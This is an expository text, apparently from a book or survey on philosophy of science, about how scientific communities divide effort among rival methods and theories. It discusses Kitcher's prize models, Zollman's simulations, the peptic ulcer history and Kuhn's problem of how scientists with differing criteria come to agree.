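Kitcher suggests a less flattering way to divide a community. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and everyone in the successful group has the same chance of winning it. A promising method is more likely to find the structure, but the more chemists use it, the smaller each one's chance of winning the prize if it succeeds.

A split is stable if nobody would gain by moving. An X-ray chemist stays put if

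p1(n)/n ≥ p2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

and a model builder stays put if

p2(N − n)/(N − n) ≥ p1(n + 1)/(n + 1)

In the example, the prize-seekers settle at sixteen X-ray chemists and four model builders. Each X-ray chemist has a 0.0249 chance of the prize, which would fall to 0.0236 if they switched to model building. Each model builder has a 0.0247 chance, which would fall to 0.0240 if they switched to X-ray chemistry. At fifteen to five a model builder would gain by switching, and at seventeen to three an X-ray chemist would, so the community ends up at sixteen to four wherever it starts.

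| How the twenty chemists choose | X-rays : models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 13 : 7 | 0.515 |
| Varied weights, leads of 0.3 and 0.2 | 12 : 8 | 0.515 |
| Competition for a prize | 16 : 4 | 0.498 |
| Equal weights, leads of 0.3 and 0.2 | 20 : 0 | 0.432 |
| Varied weights, leads of 0.1 and 0.4 | 4 : 16 | 0.404 |
| Equal weights, leads of 0.1 and 0.4 | 0 : 20 | 0.259 |

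Competition draws too many scientists to the better method because prize-seekers are happy to share in a success that their colleagues would probably have achieved without them. The sixteenth X-ray chemist adds 0.011 to the community's chance of success but would add 0.019 by building models instead. Still, the resulting division of effort isn't bad. It doesn't depend on which method looks simpler, and prize-seekers switch methods if the prospects change.

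Kuhn's lucky split beats the prize-seekers' split partly because of the assumption that only one method can succeed. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the best split becomes fourteen to six, which gives a 0.461 chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 0.458 for sixteen to four and 0.457 for twelve to eight. The best split now leans further toward the better method because a success with models adds nothing if the X-ray group also succeeds.

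Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this feature of discovery to explain the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and none to someone who makes it a week later. He treats reward schemes as ways to allocate scientists among research programs, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how the rule draws scientists both to the project most likely to succeed and to projects with fewer competitors, where they have a better chance of being first.

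Others doubt that the rule is so beneficial. Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the defense assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule discourages checking. This seems a serious problem, since a community gains little from spreading out over several methods if it can't trust the first success announced. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the rule no longer looks like it regulates the division of labor once one considers how news of a discovery spreads through a community.

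Competition can also fail to select the right people. In the model in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song 2016), scientists decide whether to leave their usual work and race to solve a big problem. Entering the race requires some investment. In one example, the renowned Alice, the mid-career Bob and the junior Carol could all work on deciphering some ancient symbols, but it is worthwhile for only two of them to enter. If Alice and Carol are in, Bob should stay out, even though he would make faster progress than Carol. That outcome is stable, as is the more plausible one in which Alice and Bob enter. The paper also reports a finding by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren that seemingly unfair credit, such as extra credit for people who are already famous, can improve how scientists are divided among problems, though in some cases no adjustment of this kind produces the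 best division.

### Whether competition makes scientists bolder

Gross and Bergstrom (2025) argue in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* that competition may offset the incentives that push scientists toward safe work. In their model, each scientist chooses how risky a project to pursue. Riskier projects fail more often but produce more valuable results when they succeed, and the most valuable results win a limited number of prizes.

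If everyone has to compete, as junior researchers do for faculty jobs, a safe project rarely wins. In a very large community with prizes for a quarter of its members, everyone chooses a project with a one-in-four chance of success. Projects vary more in smaller communities, because somebody with a safe project can hope that enough of the others fail.

The result is different when scientists can opt out of competing for a place in an elite journal. Suppose publishing there is worth twice as much as publishing in an ordinary journal, and the elite journal has room for a quarter of the community. Half the scientists then aim for the elite journal with projects that have an even chance of success, while the other half do work that is certain to succeed. If publishing in the elite journal is worth at least four times as much, no scientist chooses the work that is certain to succeed.

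The scientists in this example are identical, so the rewards alone divide them into bold and cautious groups, without the varied temperaments Kuhn described. But the model describes only how risky each scientist's project is, and scientists who take the same risk could be working on the same theory or on different ones. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* argues that, even in theory, using credit to get a desirable mix of mavericks and followers is less straightforward than it seems.

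### Methods that need a critical mass

The first chemist to work on a method may accomplish almost nothing until there are enough colleagues to share equipment and check results. Kitcher's second return function allows for this with an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If n people work on a method and M are enough to realize its full prospects, the chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/M, until n reaches M, and p after that.

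Suppose M is six, and the twenty chemists and the prospects are as before. Any split with at least six people on each method achieves the full prospects of both, giving the community a 0.8 chance of success. Prize-seekers can maintain such a split, at thirteen to seven, but they may never reach it. If all twenty start on X-rays, each has a 0.025 chance of the prize. A lone model builder would have only a 0.022 chance, so nobody switches, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.5.

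Kitcher concludes that large communities can get stuck on one method, but adds that the real problem is an M that is too big. In his formula M is a fixed fraction of the community, so it grows as the community does. If M stayed at six while the community grew to forty, each X-ray chemist would have only a 0.0125 chance of winning the prize, and someone would leave. Prize-seekers therefore get stuck when a method needs many people before it shows any promise.

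They can escape if several leave together. Two chemists who start building models at the same time each have a 0.039 chance, and others then have reason to join them. For this reason Kitcher sees some value in autocratic laboratory heads, who can redirect a whole group of students at once.

Kuhn's mechanism does much better here than with the first return function. The eight chemists who prefer models for their simplicity start building them without calculating whether going first is worthwhile, which helps when a method needs people working on it before it looks promising enough to join. The twelve-to-eight split achieves the full 0.8, and even the unlucky split of four to sixteen gives 0.67, which is better than leaving everyone on X-rays.

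A community can also get stuck because of its history. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes a result by William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who assume that a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. The same new evidence can then persuade few scientists or many, depending on how many had already adopted the theory, and the community may settle permanently on the worse theory. Even if a community starts with a good division of labor of the kind Kitcher describes, it might therefore not last.

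### From methods to theories

In the phlogiston fable, the chemists choose between theories, and a community's hard work can make even a false theory look better. To handle this, Kitcher assumes that one of the two theories is true, theory 1 with probability q1 and theory 2 with probability q2, and that a false theory never overcomes all its problems. If everyone works on theory 1, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false, so the expected value is (q1 − q2)u1.

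If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u2, when the true theory overcomes its problems and its rival fails to. Otherwise it gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when it has as many people as it can use, and suppose there are enough people to give both theories that chance. Dividing is better if

p·u2 > (q1 − q2)u1

With the fable's probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, u1 = 10 and u2 = 5, the right-hand side is 0.2, so dividing is better if p is above 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the right-hand side is 4, and p has to be above 0.8. Kitcher's ruler was therefore right to be alarmed by a mass conversion on such weak evidence, but the case for dividing the chemists would have weakened quickly as the evidence grew.

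The inequality depends heavily on how bad it is for everyone to work on the false theory. Kitcher sets this loss equal to the gain from everyone working on the true one. If the wasted effort earned nothing instead, working together on theory 1 would be worth 5.1 in the fable, and dividing could never be worth more than 5. A community that would spend decades on the wrong theory has much more need to hedge than one that can notice its mistake and start again easily.

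The desire for credit can also help divide the effort. If scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they will tend to divide in proportion to the two theories' probabilities. In the fable, 51 percent would work on one theory and 49 percent on the other, which is about what the ruler wanted.

### What the models assume scientists know

Kitcher's prize-seekers need to know how many people are working on each method and how much another person would help. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) doubt that real scientists know either. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple individuals follow rules, to test what happens when scientists lack this knowledge.

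One simulation placed 500 scientists on a surface where distance represented how hard it was to hear about someone's work. The scientists chose between two projects with equal potential and equal payoffs, but one was harder because it needed more people. Each scientist counted the colleagues within range and joined the project where they expected to contribute the most. When everyone could see everyone else, which took a range of about 24 units, most correctly chose the harder project. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

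In the model, a scientist who can see ten colleagues acts as if the community had eleven members, and a community that small should put everyone on the easier project. Real scientists who know ten people in a field don't conclude that it has only eleven members. Muldoon and Weisberg consider letting scientists treat their acquaintances as a sample, but object that people mostly know others who do similar work, and that nobody knows how big the whole community is. The first objection is good. The second seems weaker, because even a rough guess at the size of the field would probably prevent the most extreme result.

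They also question whether scientists could agree about the return functions. Phlogiston chemistry never had any chance of explaining how substances react, so a figure like 0.3 can only be a bet that scientists are willing to make, and their bets will differ. In the simulations, modest disagreement about how easy the projects were put 1 percent of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, and wide disagreement put 7 percent there. This rose to nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, too many always worked on the easier project. In a community of 50, too many worked on the harder one, and about 17 percent were on the wrong project even with the least disagreement.

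Combining the two kinds of ignorance gave the most interesting result for Kuhn's argument. When the scientists could see only 5 to 9 units and also disagreed about difficulty, they came closer to the best split than when they disagreed but could see somewhat farther. Short sight pushed everyone toward the easier project, but some scientists underestimated the harder project's difficulty and so worked on it. Muldoon and Weisberg don't find this epistemically interesting, since one distortion merely happened to cancel another. But Kuhn's mechanism is the same sort of accident. Because it doesn't depend on information about what other people are doing, ignorance of that can't disrupt it, but it can't correct itself either.

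Much of Kitcher's argument survives this criticism. Muldoon and Weisberg agree that communities are often right to hedge their bets, and that self-interest can help them do it. The calculation of the best split also stands, because it describes what would be good for the community whether or not individual scientists know enough to find it. But Muldoon and Weisberg reject the conclusion that the priority rule brings real communities close to that split. Strevens favored the rule partly because it sends more people to the project with the best prospects. If too many scientists have already gone there out of ignorance, the rule makes things worse, and perhaps nobody will work on the less promising project at all.

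In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) himself examines how the rule can fall short. As Viola explains the argument, it can take years to measure a project's success objectively, and until then other scientists have to judge it. They may undervalue the progress of a project they dislike and cut its funding before it has produced much. Scientists who foresee this stay with popular projects.

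Disagreement alone could prevent crowding, without any prize. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who pointed out that scientists disagree about which method will work, so even people who care only about the truth might spread out. This is close to Kuhn's view and has the same weakness, and sometimes everyone makes the same mistake.

A community can also plan how to divide its effort instead of relying on individual choices. Funding agencies can pay for a neglected method, though they can also concentrate money on one approach. In July 2014, almost eight hundred European scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a brain on computers. They feared that its enormous budget would displace other ways of studying the brain. Viola adds that scientists can't move between methods as freely as the models suppose, because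 learning a new one may take months and some people will never switch. It may take less effort to train students differently from the start, by varying doctoral programs and hiring professors who are committed to different methods. But whoever plans this has to guess how much variety the field will need in ten years, and it is already hard to tell how much it needs now.

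## Simulated communities with mixed standards and temperaments

The chemists in Kitcher's model know from the start how promising each method is. Real scientists learn this mostly by using a method, so once everyone has dropped a good method, they have no further chance to learn that it is good. Agent-based models can represent this problem. They can also show how long a division of labor lasts, which matters because a community gains little from exploring the better theory if it never settles on it.

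### Learning from slot machines

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities of scientists who face a bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler has two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Trying the machine that looks worse will probably cost money, but that machine might be the better one.

In Zollman's version, the machines are two scientific methods. Every round has the same four steps:

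1. Each scientist chooses the method that they currently expect to succeed more often.
2. They apply it 1,000 times and count the successes.
3. They share the result with the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Everyone revises their estimates in light of all the results they have seen.

No simulated scientist tries a method they think is inferior just to learn about it. Zollman thinks this is fairly realistic, because science rewards present success and each scientist would rather leave the exploring to others.

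Two positive numbers, α and β, describe what a scientist believes about a method. The scientist reasons as if they had already seen α successes and β failures, so they expect a success rate of α/(α + β). After s successes in n further trials, the expected rate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). For example, a scientist with α = β = 4 expects a success rate of 0.5, and raises this to 0.6 after seeing 8 successes in 12 trials. A scientist with α = β = 44 also starts at 0.5 but moves only to 0.52 after the same trials. Zollman calls beliefs like the second scientist's extreme, though "confident" might be clearer.

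A lone scientist can get stuck using the worse of two methods. Suppose method 1 succeeds 80 percent of the time, but the scientist expects it to succeed only 25 percent of the time. Method 2 succeeds 75 percent of the time, as the scientist believes. The scientist will use method 2, get roughly the expected results, and never discover the mistake about method 1. A community can get stuck in the same way if the better method happens to do badly for a while and everyone gives up on it.

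Zollman made misleading results likely by giving the two methods success rates of 50 and 49.9 percent. He ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds and counted it as a success only if everyone had settled on the better method. When the scientists began with weak beliefs (α and β between 0 and 4), communities succeeded more often if each member heard from only two neighbors than if everyone heard from everyone. In a fully connected community, a misleading early result reached all the members at once, and they all switched.

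When scientists were very confident (α and β of up to 7,000), the order reversed and fully connected communities did best. Their members kept using both methods long enough to test them properly, then shared enough evidence to agree. Confident scientists who heard from only two neighbors often still disagreed when the simulation ended. Confidence and sparse communication each helped, but the combination did worse than either alone. Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, which lasts long enough to identify the better method and then gives way to agreement.

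Confidence preserves the differences that people start with but doesn't create new ones. If seven scientists are each equally likely to favor either method initially, there is only a 1 in 128 chance that nobody favors the better one. But if they all had the same teachers and start out favoring the worse method, more confidence will only prolong that preference.

### What happened with peptic ulcers

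Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that the main cause was a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, but in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His staining method was poor at detecting this kind of bacterium.

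On the usual account, Palmer's study persuaded almost everyone to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. That was reasonable, since the study was large and the opposing evidence looked weaker. Zollman suggested that medicine might have done better if fewer people had heard about the study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims to have found the bacteria responsible had failed to replicate. Edward Rosenow, for example, had blamed infections in places like the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing those infections surgically. Meanwhile, surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve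 that controls acid secretion. Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress, so they weren't just choosing between acid and bacteria.

Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show the harm of too much communication, and they doubt that a better example will be easy to find. This seems right, but it weakens the argument for diversity less. For decades, hardly anyone in medicine worked on the correct hypothesis. If anything, the corrected history is more worrying, because stubbornness about one misleading study wouldn't have been enough. Someone needed a reason to take bacteria seriously after years of disappointing results, while the rival treatments seemed to be working.

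The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently very successfully. But he couldn't get his results published, the authorities eventually fined him, and the community learned almost nothing from its dissenter.

### Stubbornness and differing criteria

A stubborn scientist can look much like one who, as Kuhn described, weighs the criteria for choosing a theory differently from colleagues. When new measurements count against a theory, the stubborn scientist may keep it because they are still confident that it is accurate, while the other may keep it because it is simple.

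All of Zollman's scientists judge methods by their success rate and revise their beliefs by the same rule. He takes his results to show, against Kuhn, that a community can stay diverse without differing standards. His scientists disagree only about what each method's success rate is, and enough data can settle that. If a scientist's initial belief about a method is worth 7,000 trials, it carries about 41 percent of the weight in their estimate after 10,000 real trials, and less than 7 percent after 100,000.

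Differences in weights don't disappear in this way. In the earlier toy example, Theory 2 leads by 0.2 on simplicity. A scientist who gives accuracy a weight of 0.1 would switch to Theory 1 only if it led by more than 1.8 on accuracy, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scientist could accept every measurement and still prefer Theory 2.

Stubbornness is a reasonable substitute for Kuhn's differing criteria for studying whether a period of parallel work helps. It is less suitable for studying how that period ends, because Zollman's model makes agreement look easier than it would be among scientists who want different things from a theory.

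### Four ways of evaluating a theory

*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to Kuhn's subject with a model that varies how scientists evaluate theories. The model has three theories, each a branching structure of 85 arguments that scientists explore a little at a time. An argument from one theory can attack an argument from another, for instance by revealing a flaw in a study. An argument counts as defended if its own theory has an answer to every attack on it. Once scientists have explored everything, only the best theory has an answer to every attack. Early on, it may look worse than its rivals because nobody has found those answers yet.

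The scientists periodically compare the theories using one of four rules. One rule favors the theory with the most defended arguments, and another favors the one with the fewest undefended arguments, or anomalies. A third multiplies a theory's anomalies by its number of discovered arguments, so an anomaly counts less against a young theory than an old one. The last compares the proportion of each theory's discovered arguments that are anomalies.

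These rules can disagree even when everybody has the same information. Borg and colleagues give an example with a small theory that has three discovered arguments, one of them defended, and a larger theory that has six, three of them defended:

| Rule | Small theory | Large theory | Preferred theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most defended arguments | 1 | 3 | Large |
| Fewest anomalies | 2 | 3 | Small |
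| Lowest anomalies × arguments | 6 | 18 | Small |
| Lowest proportion of anomalies | 0.67 | 0.5 | Large |

The choice of rule made a big difference in the simulations, which had 10,000 runs for most settings. Counting defended arguments worked worst. Judging theories by their proportion of anomalies worked very well when the problem was easy, but the multiplication rule did better in fully connected communities when the problem was hard. The more successful rules made scientists change theories more often, so they learned enough about each theory to compare them accurately.

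Borg and colleagues also simulated cautious scientists, who switched theories only after a rival had come out ahead in ten evaluations, and only if its lead was at least roughly 10 percent. In Zollman's kind of model, such caution can protect a good theory from being dropped too early. In this model, it improved the success rate only in fully connected communities that counted defended arguments. In other cases it had no effect or made things worse. However, the model ignores the effort and resources needed to change theories, which could make frequent switching impractical in real science.

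The relationship between diversity and success was also complicated. Borg and colleagues measured diversity by the share of rounds in which the scientists had not all settled on one theory. With the defended-arguments rule and a hard problem, success peaked at two levels of diversity, below 10 percent and between 70 and 80 percent. With the proportion rule, success declined slowly as diversity increased.

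These results don't directly test Kuhn's argument, however, because Borg and colleagues only compared communities in which everyone used the same rule. If half of a community had counted defended arguments and the other half had counted anomalies, the two halves would have favored different theories in the table. The results still give Kuhn's argument slight support, because the best rule depended on how hard the problem was. Scientists usually don't know this in advance, so a community might do well to hedge between rules as well as between theories.

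### Different standards within one community

Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated communities whose scientists have different standards. In their main simulations, a research approach consists of ten choices, each between two options, and the value of each choice depends on five of the others. Thirty scientists start from random approaches. At each step, a scientist tries changing one choice and keeps the change if the new approach is better by their own standards. Then they look at their colleagues' approaches and adopt one if they prefer it to their own.

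The parameter d controls how much the scientists' standards differ. It is the probability that the value of a given option, in a given combination with others, is controversial. All the scientists agree about how good every approach is when d is 0, and they can disagree about the value of every option in every combination when d is 1.

When everyone had the same standards, the result resembled Zollman's. Scientists who heard from only two neighbors eventually did better than scientists who heard from everyone, because the fully connected communities settled too quickly on a mediocre approach and stayed with it. When standards differed, more communication was better. With d at about 0.3 or above, fully connected communities did better than the best uniform ones, provided their members also shared the approaches they had tried and rejected. However, the uniform communities were ahead for roughly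 the first 30 to 40 steps.

The rejected approaches matter because what one scientist rejects may meet another's criteria. If scientists share only their favorites, these discoveries are lost. Michelini and Osorio mention the real example of Lavoisier and his colleagues, who used phlogiston theorists' experimental results to develop their own theory. Scientists get little credit for reporting what didn't work, so the sharing that makes diversity useful in this model may be hard to achieve in practice.

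The advantage of diverse communities in Michelini and Osorio's simulations depends on how success is measured. They measured a community's success by how satisfied its members were, on average, with their own approaches by their own standards. When they instead picked one member's standards at random, treated them as correct, and judged everyone by them, diverse communities never outperformed uniform ones, and they did worse the more diverse they were.

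An average over members is the wrong measure of whether a community has spread its risk, so this result is less damaging to Kuhn than it looks, even though he presumably wanted science to find better theories rather than to have satisfied scientists. If seven of Kitcher's twenty chemists build models and only model building works, the average will be low because the other thirteen used the wrong method, but the community has still found the structure. A fairer test would measure how good the best approach found by anyone was, and whether the others could later recognize it. Neither measure of success in the simulations does this, so whether Kuhn's mechanism helps a community find a single best theory is still open.

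### Mavericks and followers

Scientists can also differ in temperament while agreeing about which theories are good. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents research approaches as points on a landscape, with more significant approaches at higher points. Simulated scientists explore the landscape without seeing it in advance. Followers are drawn to approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. A third group ignores what everyone else does.

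Communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and communities of mavericks did far better than both. In mixed communities, mavericks made followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought a mixture would be ideal in many fields. In this attractive picture, careful scientists map the new territory that bold ones find.

Later work has criticized Weisberg and Muldoon's model. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that errors led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusions, and that they hadn't shown that dividing the labor improves discovery. They also argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that in complicated landscapes it isn't clear that learning from others helps much. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduces the original results in another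 programming language, but finds that small changes in the scientists' rules of behavior can produce importantly different results.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objects instead that if mavericks do so much better than everyone else, the model seems to imply that all scientists should be mavericks, which undercuts the case for a mixture. Thoma attributes this problem to implausible modeling choices and offers an alternative model in which a division between people who explore and people who follow up helps under some conditions. Samuli Pöyhönen's 2017 landscape model also supports variety, and Michelini and Osorio cite it for the view that a mixture of learning strategies tends to benefit science.

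The repaired models therefore support the idea that a mixture of temperaments is useful, but the original model does not. They support Kuhn only indirectly, because his scientists would disagree about how high each point on the landscape is. Mavericks and followers agree about the heights but react differently to what their colleagues are doing.

### Copying whatever seems to work

The follower's strategy seems most sensible when followers copy only the colleagues who are doing well. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, examined this in 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists. The scientists run experiments on an artificial world that contains some real patterns and a lot of noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network meant to capture the patterns. Scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data collected so far, but Louis and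 Dubova can also check it against the world itself.

The scientists consistently overrated their theories, even when they didn't learn from each other, and they did so more as the world became more complex. Part of the reason is overfitting, where a theory fits chance patterns in the available data and then fails on new data. An overfitted theory looks successful, so others copy it.

When scientists strongly preferred to copy apparently successful colleagues, the worst theories got better and the best ones got worse. The correlation between this preference and actual quality was 0.36 for the bottom quarter of theories, −0.57 for the top quarter, and close to zero (−0.05) for the average theory. Theories within a community also became more alike. The typical distance between their predictions was about 5 in the simulations with the strongest preference for success, compared with about 21 in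 those with the weakest.

If every poor theory does damage, getting rid of them by copying success may be worth the loss of some excellent ones. But Kuhn's argument is about preserving the theory that eventually turns out to be best, and copying success makes that harder.

Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that would make theories look as successful as possible. The search favored strong copying and theories flexible enough to overfit. Compared with random settings, those chosen near the end of the search ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

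This illustrates what Kuhn feared from a shared rule, since everyone follows the same misleading signal. But as in Borg and colleagues' model, all the scientists in a given run had the same learning strategy, so the simulations show a danger of uniformity without showing that a mixture of strategies would avoid it.

Randomness may also be a much simpler remedy than differing criteria. Wu (2024), in *Better than Best*, found that a group can do better when each member adopts a randomly chosen solution that improves on their own than when everyone adopts the best solution they know of. The randomness keeps members from all choosing the same solution, even if they agree on which solutions are better.

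### When it pays to share a standard

Mixed standards may also be hard to sustain, because scientists benefit from sharing a standard with their colleagues. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) compare scientific standards to computer operating systems in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*. An operating system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because programmers write more software for it. Similarly, a scientist whose standard is widespread has more people to collaborate with and a larger audience for the results. Switching standards means learning new techniques and getting to know a new community.

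De Langhe and Greiff point out that scientists in Kitcher's model compete for a prize under a single standard, which determines what counts as a solution and how much the prize is worth. If there are several standards, the prize for solving a problem grows with the number of people who think the problem is important. Scientists who share a standard still compete with each other, but they all gain when others adopt it.

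Suppose, in the example of the twenty chemists, that each method comes with its own standard and that the value of a prize is proportional to the number of chemists using that method. A chemist's expected reward then depends only on the method's total chance of success, which increases with every recruit. If at least seven chemists start on X-rays, all twenty end up using X-rays. If five or fewer do, all twenty end up building models, the less promising method. With six, the outcome depends on who moves first. The sixteen-to-four split that competition produced in the original example is no longer stable.

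De Langhe and Greiff conclude that the usual results about competition and the division of labor don't hold when the number of standards changes. For Kuhn's argument, this means that diversity of standards can erode even if it is good for the community. But their standards are more like Kuhn's paradigms than his weightings. An astronomer who cares unusually strongly about simplicity can still use the same instruments and read the same papers as everyone else, and so faces less pressure to conform. The pressure would be greater on someone whose criteria were so unusual that colleagues didn't recognize their results as solutions.

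### Which kinds of diversity to promote

Many things can keep a simulated community diverse, including some undesirable ones. In a 2023 review of models like Zollman's, the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor list stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups, and the unjust dismissal of what some scientists say. For example, if a dominant group ignores a marginalized one, it receives less evidence and so spends longer testing doubtful theories. The marginalized group sees everyone's results and may reach the truth sooner, though it may not get the credit.

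Wu and O'Connor don't think any of this justifies injustice or bad reasoning. They also reject limiting communication as a general policy, because it withholds useful evidence and helps little when a problem is easy. Promoting stubbornness is also a poor idea, since personality is hard to change and stubborn scientists can damage public trust by disputing a well-founded consensus.

Wu and O'Connor are more hopeful about funding. Agencies could give most of their money to the leading theories and reserve some for less promising ones, or use lotteries that give the favorites better odds. Researchers who take on the unpromising work might deserve extra compensation, since they are less likely to make a discovery. They also recommend bringing in scientists from more varied backgrounds, doing more to promote the work of those their colleagues overlook, and requiring companies to share their research,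 perhaps after a delay. Companies fund about 72 percent of American research and development, so requiring them to share it could make much more evidence available.

If funders divided the effort among theories, the variation in criteria that Kuhn described would be less necessary than he suggested. But a funding agency has to judge which theories are promising, and scientists often disagree about that. Lotteries are useful because they don't require anyone to settle the disagreement first.

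Diversity also has drawbacks. While doctors are still testing an inferior treatment, some patients receive it. The mechanisms that preserve diversity in the models generally slow agreement, and if they are too strong, the community can split permanently, with one group never adopting the better theory. Outsiders can also exploit disagreement, as tobacco companies did when they funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

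How much of this downside is worth accepting depends on the kind of problem, and scientists may not know which kind they have. Wu and O'Connor imagine a new drug that does worse than the existing one, so doctors gradually stop studying it. Stopping seems sensible unless the drug would work extremely well in combination with a treatment that nobody has tried with it.

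## How scientists with different criteria come to agree

Dividing a community's effort is useful only if the community can later use what its members find. Zollman's simulated scientists can settle their differences with enough data, but Kuhn's scientists could agree on all the data and still prefer different theories.

Schindler, in *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, calls this the problem of convergence, and notes that by some accounts it is the biggest problem for Kuhn's view. Kuhn can't avoid it by saying his argument is only about which theories scientists pursue. Schindler argues that pursuit has to end in acceptance eventually, because a theory becomes a paradigm only when a community accepts it.

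The agreement doesn't have to be unanimous, though. Priestley stayed loyal to phlogiston all his life, and chemistry lost little by it beyond his own later work. A community gets most of the benefit of a better theory once most of its members build on it, so an account of agreement needs to explain why most of them adopt it.

### Waiting for one theory to succeed

Kuhn's defenders usually answer that agreement comes with time. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene holds that arguments for one theory accumulate until everybody chooses it, whatever their individual values. K. Brad Wray similarly expects most scientists to eventually agree that one theory offers better conceptual resources than its competitors.

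Schindler finds it a bit mysterious that scientists who disagree about how to weigh the criteria today should agree in ten years. Even if the successful theory becomes much more accurate, that may not settle the disagreement, because accuracy is only one of Kuhn's criteria, and a scientist may reasonably give up some of it for simplicity, for example to avoid overfitting.

However, scientists can change their choices without changing their weights. In the earlier toy example, twelve of the twenty scientists choose Theory 1 when it leads by 0.3 on accuracy and Theory 2 leads by 0.2 on simplicity. If further work raises Theory 1's lead on accuracy to 0.8, sixteen choose it, with everyone's weights unchanged.

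Even with the largest possible lead on accuracy, three of the twenty would keep the simpler theory. More scientists choose Theory 1 if its disadvantage on simplicity also shrinks. Eighteen choose it when it leads by 0.5 on accuracy and trails by only 0.05 on simplicity. Schindler also seems to overstate how evenly Kuhn treated the criteria, since Kuhn called accuracy the most nearly decisive of them. If few scientists give accuracy a very low weight, a large lead on accuracy may be enough in practice.

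Schindler has another objection, which is harder to answer. Arguments for a theory accumulate partly because scientists have already switched to it and are working on it. If they had stayed with the other theory, it might have gained just as many arguments. A community could therefore converge on a theory because it was popular early.

This worry is smaller when the community has spread its risk. If twelve people work on one theory and eight on the other, each theory has several people looking for arguments, so a large difference in what they find is some evidence about the theories themselves. If the split is nineteen to one, the difference may mostly reflect how many people were looking on each side.

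### A theory that wins on every criterion

Differences in weighting can't make scientists disagree when one theory dominates its rivals, meaning that it is at least as good as they are on every criterion and better on some. Laudan and Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, combine this idea with the assumption that scientists have different standards. They argue that different standards explain why scientists disagree and why anybody develops a new theory, which uniform standards can't, and that dominance explains how the disagreement ends.

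The table gives the total scores of three theories for three scientists, who each put most of their weight on a different criterion. The numbers after each theory are its scores for accuracy, simplicity and scope.

| Weights on accuracy, simplicity, scope | Theory A (0.8, 0.7, 0.9) | Theory B (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | Theory C (0.6, 0.9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
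| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Theory A dominates Theory B, so all three scientists prefer A to B. Theory A doesn't dominate Theory C, which is simpler, so the scientist who cares most about simplicity chooses C.

No choice of weights could put B ahead of A. A's lead in the total is

w₁(0.8 − 0.6) + w₂(0.7 − 0.6) + w₃(0.9 − 0.5)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. Every difference in brackets is positive and no weight is negative, so the total is positive too. If two theories tie on some criteria, a scientist who cares only about those criteria will be indifferent, but still has no reason to prefer the dominated theory.

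Dominance also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of scale. To see that A dominates B, scientists only need to know which theory does better on each criterion.

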